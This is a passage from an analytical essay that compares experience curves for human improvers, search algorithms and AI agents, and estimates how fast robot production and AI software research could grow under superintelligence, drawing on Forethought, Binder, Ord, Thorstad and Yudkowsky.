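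With k = 1, a single replacement loses the good version, so it lasts about ten attempts. With k = 3, the person can go back to it unless three attempts in a row replace it, which has a chance of one in a thousand. It therefore lasts roughly a thousand attempts, far longer than it takes to find another. With k = 2, it lasts about 100 attempts, the same as the time it takes to find another. The same comparison holds for even better versions, which is why progress either stalls or continues indefinitely.

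Beyond the threshold, a longer memory soon stops making the curve steeper. In this example, a person who draws on three attempts has the same long-run slope as one who draws on a thousand. The model therefore allows for both the commenter's ten-year-olds, who might never get past a plateau, and the replier's view that a superintelligence would have the same slope as competent adults.

The slope also depends on α, which determines how strongly a person avoids rewriting components that are already good. For a person with enough memory, the distance from a perfect score falls as the number of attempts to the power −1/3 if α is 0.5, and to the power −1/2 if α is 1. No value of α gives a steeper curve than that. Better judgement about what to change can therefore steepen the curve only up to this limit, because new versions are still random. To exceed it, an improver would have to write better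 new versions, a skill the model doesn't represent.

Yin and colleagues compared the model with three sets of records: 776,721 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, the careers of people involved in 58,111 startups, and 170,350 attacks by terrorist organisations. They separated the people and organisations that eventually succeeded after a series of failures from those that had not succeeded and had made no attempt for at least five years. Success meant winning a grant, taking a company public or selling it for a high price, or, for a terrorist attack, killing at least one person.

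The two groups were statistically indistinguishable at their first attempt and had similar numbers of consecutive failures. But the time between failures got shorter in the group that later succeeded, approximately following a power law, and showed no such trend in the other group. The difference was already visible at the second failure. The quality of attempts also rose between the first and second in the successful group, although the evidence for grants was weak (p = 0.09). Quality did not improve significantly in the unsuccessful group.

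These improvers start level and then diverge, as they would if their slopes differed. The evidence doesn't test the model cleanly, because nobody observed how many past attempts each person drew on. Yin and colleagues also sorted people by outcome, and those who happen to be improving are more likely to succeed and to keep trying. Still, the records make it harder to maintain that all human improvers have the same slope and differ only by a constant multiple. But they include no improver better than the best people, and if the model is right, learning more thoroughly from past attempts eventually stops increasing the slope.

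### Science and tightly coupled parts

If understanding helps most on the most complicated problems, improvers who understand more could have steeper experience curves. Fleming and Sorenson (2004) tested this with American patents in *Science as a Map in Technological Search*. They treat invention as a search through combinations of components, as the search models of experience curves do. They argue that science helps inventors find useful combinations, rule out fruitless ones and persist when early results are bad.

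They took references to scientific publications as a sign that an inventor had used science, and later citations as a sign that the invention was useful. They estimated how tightly the components were coupled from how readily earlier inventors had combined the same kinds of technology with others. Science helped most when the components were highly coupled and made little difference when they were nearly independent.

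This favours the commenter, but the argument is missing a step. A benefit that grows with coupling makes the experience curve steeper only if coupling also grows as the product improves. Suppose science makes success twice as likely when two parts must change together and eight times as likely when four must. If the product always requires four parts to change together, an inventor who uses science has a constant eightfold advantage, which is a one-time gain. If the number of coupled parts instead rises gradually from two to four, the advantage rises from twofold to eightfold, and the curve is steeper for as long as coupling keeps increasing.

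In search models, science could also make the slope steeper even with constant coupling, if it let an inventor settle some of the parts in advance so that fewer had to change by trial and error. Patent citations can't show which mechanism was at work, because they measure the usefulness of finished inventions, not the number of attempts behind them. Inventors who read scientific papers may also be better trained or choose more promising problems.

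The comparison is between people who used existing science and people who didn't. A superintelligence would presumably start with all published science, but the best human engineers start with nearly all of it in their own fields, so its advantage over them would depend on undiscovered science.

### Algorithms that choose experiments

Self-driving laboratories allow a more controlled comparison because an algorithm and a simpler reference method can search the same space of possible experiments. In the benchmarks that Adesiji and colleagues collected, the algorithms typically needed a sixth as many experiments as the reference method, and their advantage tended to grow with the number of variables.

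A simple example shows why we might expect such growth. Suppose a good result requires every variable to be within the right fifth of its range. Random sampling then needs about 25 experiments with two variables, 3,125 with five and nearly ten million with ten. An algorithm that learned the effect of each variable separately, using ten experiments for each, would need 20, 50 and 100. Its advantage over random sampling would grow from almost nothing with two variables to about 100,000-fold with ten.

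The largest advantage over random sampling in the benchmarks was only 100-fold. The variables in real materials interact, unlike those in this example, so an algorithm can't learn about each one in isolation. Often only a few of the variables matter much, which helps random sampling. The benchmarks also limit how large an advantage anyone can measure. Many of them use a fixed set of results other researchers have already obtained, and if the set has 500 entries, random sampling can't need more than 500 experiments to find the best one.

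Adesiji and colleagues also compared the best results after equal numbers of experiments, and found that the algorithms' lead was largest after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable. In a bounded search, the simpler method eventually catches up, so the lead would be expected to grow and then shrink even if the algorithms were far superior. An experience curve for a product that kept changing might not have such a bound.

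The algorithms' growing advantage over random sampling is good evidence that slopes can differ between search methods. But these algorithms are narrow tools that choose among variables people have selected, so their results don't show what a more general intelligence would do.

### AI agents on longer tasks

General AI agents can choose their own approach to a problem, so they are a closer match for human improvers. In 2024, *RE-Bench*, from the evaluation group METR, compared agents with human experts on seven research problems in machine learning. When both had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agents.

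Those models are long obsolete, but the 2026 programming contest that Liu and colleagues analysed had the same pattern over several days. The agents improved quickly and then levelled off, while the best people overtook them. In both comparisons the machines started well ahead but had a flatter curve.

One possible reason for the agents' flatter curve is that they kept to their first approach when a different one would have worked better. Under Yin and colleagues' model, an agent can't learn from a series of failed attempts if it never makes a second one. If that is the reason, developers may be able to correct the habit by changing how they train the models or organise the models' work, and the flatter curve would be a poor guide to what a superintelligence would do.

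The steady increase in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete doesn't settle whether better improvers have had steeper curves either. Suppose a task that takes a person H hours takes an agent H²/8 hours. The agent needs half an hour for a two-hour task, eight hours for an eight-hour task and 128 hours for a 32-hour task. A new model that is ten times as fast at everything needs H²/80 hours, so it matches people on tasks of 80 hours instead of eight. This one-time gain extends the range of tasks on which the agent beats people tenfold, but the time it needs still grows with the square of the time a person needs.

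To detect a change in slope, researchers would have to measure the effort of both models on short and long tasks and see whether the exponent had fallen below 2. With an exponent of 1, the machine's advantage over people would stay constant as tasks got harder. The advantage would grow, as the commenter expected, only if the exponent fell below 1.

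## What each explanation implies for growth led by superintelligence

The records don't show whether better improvers have steeper curves, so a forecaster has to work out both cases. For robots, a steeper slope shortens the whole expansion only slightly more than a one-time gain does, but for AI software it can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down.

### Forethought's calculation

In its essay on the industrial explosion, Forethought first estimates how long robots would take to double their number with today's technology if AI supplied all the thinking. American manufacturers own physical capital worth about twice the value they add in a year, so this capital could reproduce itself in roughly two years. Forethought expects that factories running day and night under better direction would need a year or less.

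A second estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs about $100,000. If it worked day and night and was twice as productive as an average manual worker, it would do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar figure and concludes that the number of robots could well double within months. Forethought estimates that the first doubling would take about a year, because the $100,000 covers only the use of existing factories, and doubling within months would require building new ones in weeks instead of a year or two.

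Production could grow by nine orders of magnitude. The Earth receives about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and a human body uses about 100 watts. If 5% of the sunlight powered robots as efficient as people, there could be 10^14 of them, a billion times the 100,000 or so humanoid robots made to date.

The last step uses the experience curve. If robots become ten times cheaper to make, their number can double ten times as fast. Based on its table of doublings for other industries, Forethought assumes that each tenfold fall in the doubling time requires one to five tenfold increases in production. Nine tenfold increases in production would then shorten the doubling time from a year to about six days in the slowest case, nine hours in the middle case and less than a second in the fastest.

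Forethought looks to animals for a realistic limit on how fast robots could multiply, rather than taking the fastest case literally. Fruit flies can double their number in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests that robot doublings could eventually take days or weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds duckweed, which can double its mass in less than 48 hours, and a bacterium that doubles in under ten minutes. These examples are only a rough guide. Robots might double more slowly than organisms because they need chip factories, or faster because evolution may have missed faster designs.

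### Adding up the doublings

The calculation gives the speed at the end of the expansion but not how long the expansion takes. It also assumes AI at the level of top humans, for which the human curve is a natural choice. The calculations below extend it to a superintelligence. They use an illustrative b = 1/3, which matches Forethought's middle case and corresponds to a learning rate of 21%.

If the first doubling takes a year, each later one takes 2^(−1/3), or 79%, as long as the one before. A billionfold expansion needs 30 doublings, so on the human curve

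total time = 1 + 0.79 + 0.63 + 0.50 + … = (1 − 2^(−10))/(1 − 2^(−1/3)) ≈ 4.8 years

Now let a superintelligence take over at the start and learn ten times as much from every new robot. After k doublings, its effective experience is 10 × 2^k − 9 times the initial amount, because the original robots still count only once. The next doubling takes (10 × 2^k − 9)^(−1/3) years, and

total time = 1 + 0.45 + 0.32 + 0.24 + … ≈ 2.9 years

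If the superintelligence instead has twice the human exponent, each doubling takes 2^(−2/3), or 63%, as long as the one before:

total time = 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = (1 − 2^(−20))/(1 − 2^(−2/3)) ≈ 2.7 years

| | Human curve | Ten times the learning per new robot | Twice the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings 1 to 5 | 3.32 years | 2.20 years | 2.43 years |
| Doublings 6 to 10 | 1.05 years | 0.49 years | 0.24 years |
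| Doublings 11 to 30 | 0.48 years | 0.22 years | 0.03 years |
| Total | 4.8 years | 2.9 years | 2.7 years |
| Doubling time at the end | 9 hours | 4 hours | 32 seconds |

Either advantage saves about two years, and the two totals differ by less than three months. Most of the time passes during the first five doublings, when production has grown at most 32-fold, too little for a steeper slope to make much difference. The one-time gain gives shorter doubling times until the number of robots has grown ninefold. If the superintelligence could also learn ten times as much from the records of the first 100,000 robots, its total would be 2.2 years, which is shorter than the total with the steeper slope.

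The final doubling times are very different, but a factory is unlikely to copy itself in 32 seconds. Most of the steeper slope's advantage comes at speeds where the calculation is no longer believable.

These sums hold the doubling time fixed until each doubling is complete. If the doubling time falls continuously, the totals are 4.3, 2.3 and 2.2 years. Other assumptions matter much more. With no learning, 30 doublings would take 30 years. Across Forethought's range of slopes, the human curve alone gives totals from 2.0 to 7.6 years, a wider range than the gap between human and superhuman learning in the table.

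The totals also assume that the robots' owners reinvest everything. People today consume about 80% of output, and a reply under Forethought's essay accepted that doublings would take five times as long if this continued. The three totals would then be about 24, 15 and 14 years.

### Newer estimates

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the economy could grow, leaving out learning, if machines did all the work and most output went into making more machines. The estimate uses the American government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Output would double about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

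Binder assumes no new technology and no research, so his result holds under both explanations of experience curves. Which explanation is right affects only how much faster growth could become. He thinks doubling every year is, if anything, a conservative estimate, because factories designed for human workers are poorly suited to robots.

Growth would be slower at the start. In Binder's model of an economy that gets human-level AI today, total production takes several years to double because the economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. A reader who reposted Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), thinks Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

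In Forethought's 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's essay, and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling times. They also think the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software.

Growth can level off even after robots take over their own production. In the model in *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), robots can come to dominate manufacturing if they make new robots faster than existing ones wear out. But if each added robot slows further growth, for example because good sites or materials run short, the robot population settles at a finite size.

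### Energy, materials and experiments

Forethought warns that its calculation leaves out factories, machines and infrastructure, any of which could hold growth back if it had a less favourable experience curve. Even an equally good curve might not help much in an industry that is already vast, such as energy, because it has less room to grow than humanoid robots, which start from almost nothing. According to a footnote in the essay, world energy use could grow by three to four orders of magnitude. With b = 1/3, that much growth would make energy equipment 10 to 22 times cheaper, while robots became a thousand times cheaper. If robots and energy equipment had to grow together, the doubling time would stop falling at about two to five weeks.

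The improver matters less when the doubling time has a minimum. The next table repeats the three sums with a fixed minimum doubling time.

| Shortest possible doubling time | Human curve | Ten times the learning per new robot | Twice the exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.8 years | 2.9 years | 2.7 years |
| One week | 5.0 years | 3.1 years | 3.1 years |
| Six weeks | 6.7 years | 5.1 years | 5.3 years |
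| Six months | 15.9 years | 15.5 years | 15.6 years |

A commenter on the essay argued that growth would be limited to the slow end of the range. Solar panels take one to four years to generate the energy used to make them, so a factory powered by them could not double faster than that. A wind turbine in Brazil took about half a year. Storage for cloudy or windless days would lengthen both times.

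This is a serious obstacle for today's equipment, but no law of nature requires it, since duckweed also lives on sunlight and doubles within days. A panel's efficiency has a physical limit, so most of the improvement would have to come from using less energy to make it. The commenter expected these energy savings to stop once panels became too fragile to survive a storm. Others suggested fusion. A superintelligence would help most here by finding a different source of energy.

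The effect of raw materials is harder to judge. Binder notes that mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth little. But cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would have a doubling time closer to two years than one.

But an input that makes up a small share of cost can still cause a long delay. Another commenter cited industry figures showing that it takes more than a decade to find and assess a mineral deposit, nearly two years to plan a mine and get permits, and 2.6 years to build it. The replier answered that a three-year construction time doesn't limit growth to one doubling every three years, because builders could start eight times as many mines in each cycle. This works if builders can predict demand three years ahead, but only for deposits that have already been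 found.

Physical experiments take time too. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives particle physics and astronomy as fields in which faster thinkers would mostly wait longer for their instruments. He adds that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that most fields are limited by researchers' thinking rather than their equipment. If thinking became cheap, investment would shift towards faster instruments and manipulators, though he accepts that building them could delay an AI's progress.

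He expected a superintelligence to avoid this delay by predicting how proteins fold and then designing molecular factories. AI has since become very good at predicting protein structures, but nobody has built such factories. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because those AI systems were specialised tools, but it suggests that the second step is much harder than the first.

For robots, waiting for results would also change the experience curve. Suppose some joints fail only after six months of use. On the human curve above, only about one robot in 240 would be six months old by the time the population was doubling every week. The makers' experience of these failures would therefore lag their cumulative production by about eight doublings. A superintelligence might predict wear from simulations or accelerated tests. If it could not, building more robots would not provide the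 missing evidence any sooner.

### Returns to AI software research

The slope matters more in software than in industry. Robots that make robots keep doubling even if their technology never improves, so any learning speeds up the doubling. With a fixed supply of chips, AI labour grows only when better software lets the same chips do more work. Each improvement therefore has to add enough labour to produce the next one, which may explain why Davidson and MacAskill find the case for industry stronger.

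Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson and Daniel Eth, measures this with r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. In the model of steps, r = g/(a + h), which is also the formula for the learning exponent b.

In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the second doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in 1.5 months, and the third doubling takes a little over one month. If the second doubling instead takes six papers, they need three months, and the third takes 4.5. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

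All the data come from human researchers. The basic method for estimating r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research. For algorithms in general, efficiency improved by about 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which gives r ≈ 4. The research group Epoch estimated an r of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

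Davidson and Eth raise these estimates to a range of 1 to 4 because the estimates omit new capabilities and improvements made after training. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 because the researchers in the data had a growing supply of chips for their experiments, while the supply in this scenario is fixed. Both adjustments are judgements, and the final range includes both outcomes.

If a share s of the slowdown comes from a human decline that AI doesn't share, then

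r for AI = (r for humans)/(1 − s)

The range becomes 0.75 to 3 if s is one third, and 1 to 4 if s is one half. If r stays on the human slope of 0.7 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the next two take about 40 and 54 days. If declining human productivity causes half of the slowdown, r is 1.4 and they take about 25 and 20 days. An AI that is ten times as productive but has the human slope would need 3, 4 and then 5.4 days. It would get much further in the first year, but each doubling would still take longer than the last.

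The human data may understate r. Forethought notes that the average quality of researchers may have changed while their number grew. Suppose efficiency and the number of researchers both grow by 30% a year, so r appears to be 1. If average ability falls by 10% a year, research effort grows by only about 20%, and r is closer to 1.5. Ekerdt and Wu's correction for ability had a similar effect on the figure for the whole American economy. Better tools have the opposite effect, because they make research effort grow faster than the number of researchers.

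Data on improvements made by AI systems may soon be available. Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. If those companies recorded the work of people and AI systems separately, along with the computing power each used, they could check whether the value of r estimated from human work still holds.

Even a high r doesn't guarantee runaway growth, because training a new system can take months. Forethought expects developers to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A 30-fold gain could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a factor of ten for a larger model. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can approach a vertical line only if the time for one full round of improvement falls rapidly towards zero. He expects faster-than-exponential growth to end when developers can't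 shorten that round any further. As with robots, there may be a minimum time that remains even with a better slope.

### Thorstad and Yudkowsky

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) defends something close to the rising-work explanation. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on farm research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. In his view, the researchers had not become lazy or poorly educated, and the difficulty is "a feature of problems, not agents", so an AI would face it too.

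He grants a "sliver of truth" to the other explanation, because part of the decline comes from the burden of knowledge, which AI handles well. The fishing argument gives a strong reason to think that a is above zero, but it doesn't show that h is small, because data on drugs per dollar and crop yields reflect only the sum of a and h.

The argument also doesn't settle whether self-improvement would speed up. In one of Thorstad's examples, the density of computer chips rose more than a millionfold while research productivity fell only 18-fold. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their numbers or speed could have grown far more than 18-fold. As Thorstad says, a small decline in productivity compounds over many rounds of improvement, but growth in research effort compounds too.

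Yudkowsky's main argument is similar. People have produced all of our technology with brains that have hardly changed, so past trends reflect how fast a constant mind overcomes rising difficulty. An AI could use its discoveries to improve the mind that makes the next ones. His simplest illustration assumes that computing speed doubles every 18 months with human researchers. Researchers who ran on those computers would need 18 months for the first doubling, nine for the second, 4.5 for the third and so on, so computing speed would become infinite after 36 months. He does not believe these numbers, but he expects such researchers to beat the human trend by a wide margin.

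Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't require people to become less productive as technology grows more complex. It works even if the only difficulty is that improvements get harder to find, as long as the researcher improves faster than the difficulty grows. Science has gained vastly more researchers without speeding up much, and he suspects that this is partly because human institutions make poor use of them.

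Ord's equation for software progress keeps this effect separate from the difficulty of ideas:

growth of A = constant × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, L is the amount of research labour, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers working at once achieve less than twice as much. If the number of chips is fixed, L is proportional to A, so progress speeds up if λ is greater than β. Suppose β is 0.75. If people duplicate so much work that λ is 0.5, progress slows down. If AI copies coordinated perfectly, λ would be 1 and progress would speed up, even with the same β.

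Yudkowsky's main evidence that building better minds is worth the effort comes from evolution. Our ancestors' brains improved without each advance taking ten times as long as the last, and human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees'. This is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns, but natural selection and engineering search for improvements in very different ways, and he accepts that the difficulty of finding them almost certainly follows a different curve in each.

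He also considers the objection that humans gained so much over chimpanzees because of one-time changes, such as language. He replies that every invention is a one-time gain, since the steam engine, for example, can be invented only once, and that there is no reason for such gains to stop at the human level. This argument resembles the replier's idea of repeated one-time gains, and it works whichever explanation is right about how difficult the problems are.

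Thorstad's better objection is that the gains would have to continue over many orders of magnitude. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in areas such as chess ratings and weather prediction. A single step that AI can't speed up would also limit the whole process. If nine tenths of the work becomes instantaneous, the whole process is only ten times faster. An estimate of r from today's software, whether 0.7 or 2, describes the early gains. Davidson and Eth agree that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches its physical limits, and nobody knows how far above human ability those limits are.
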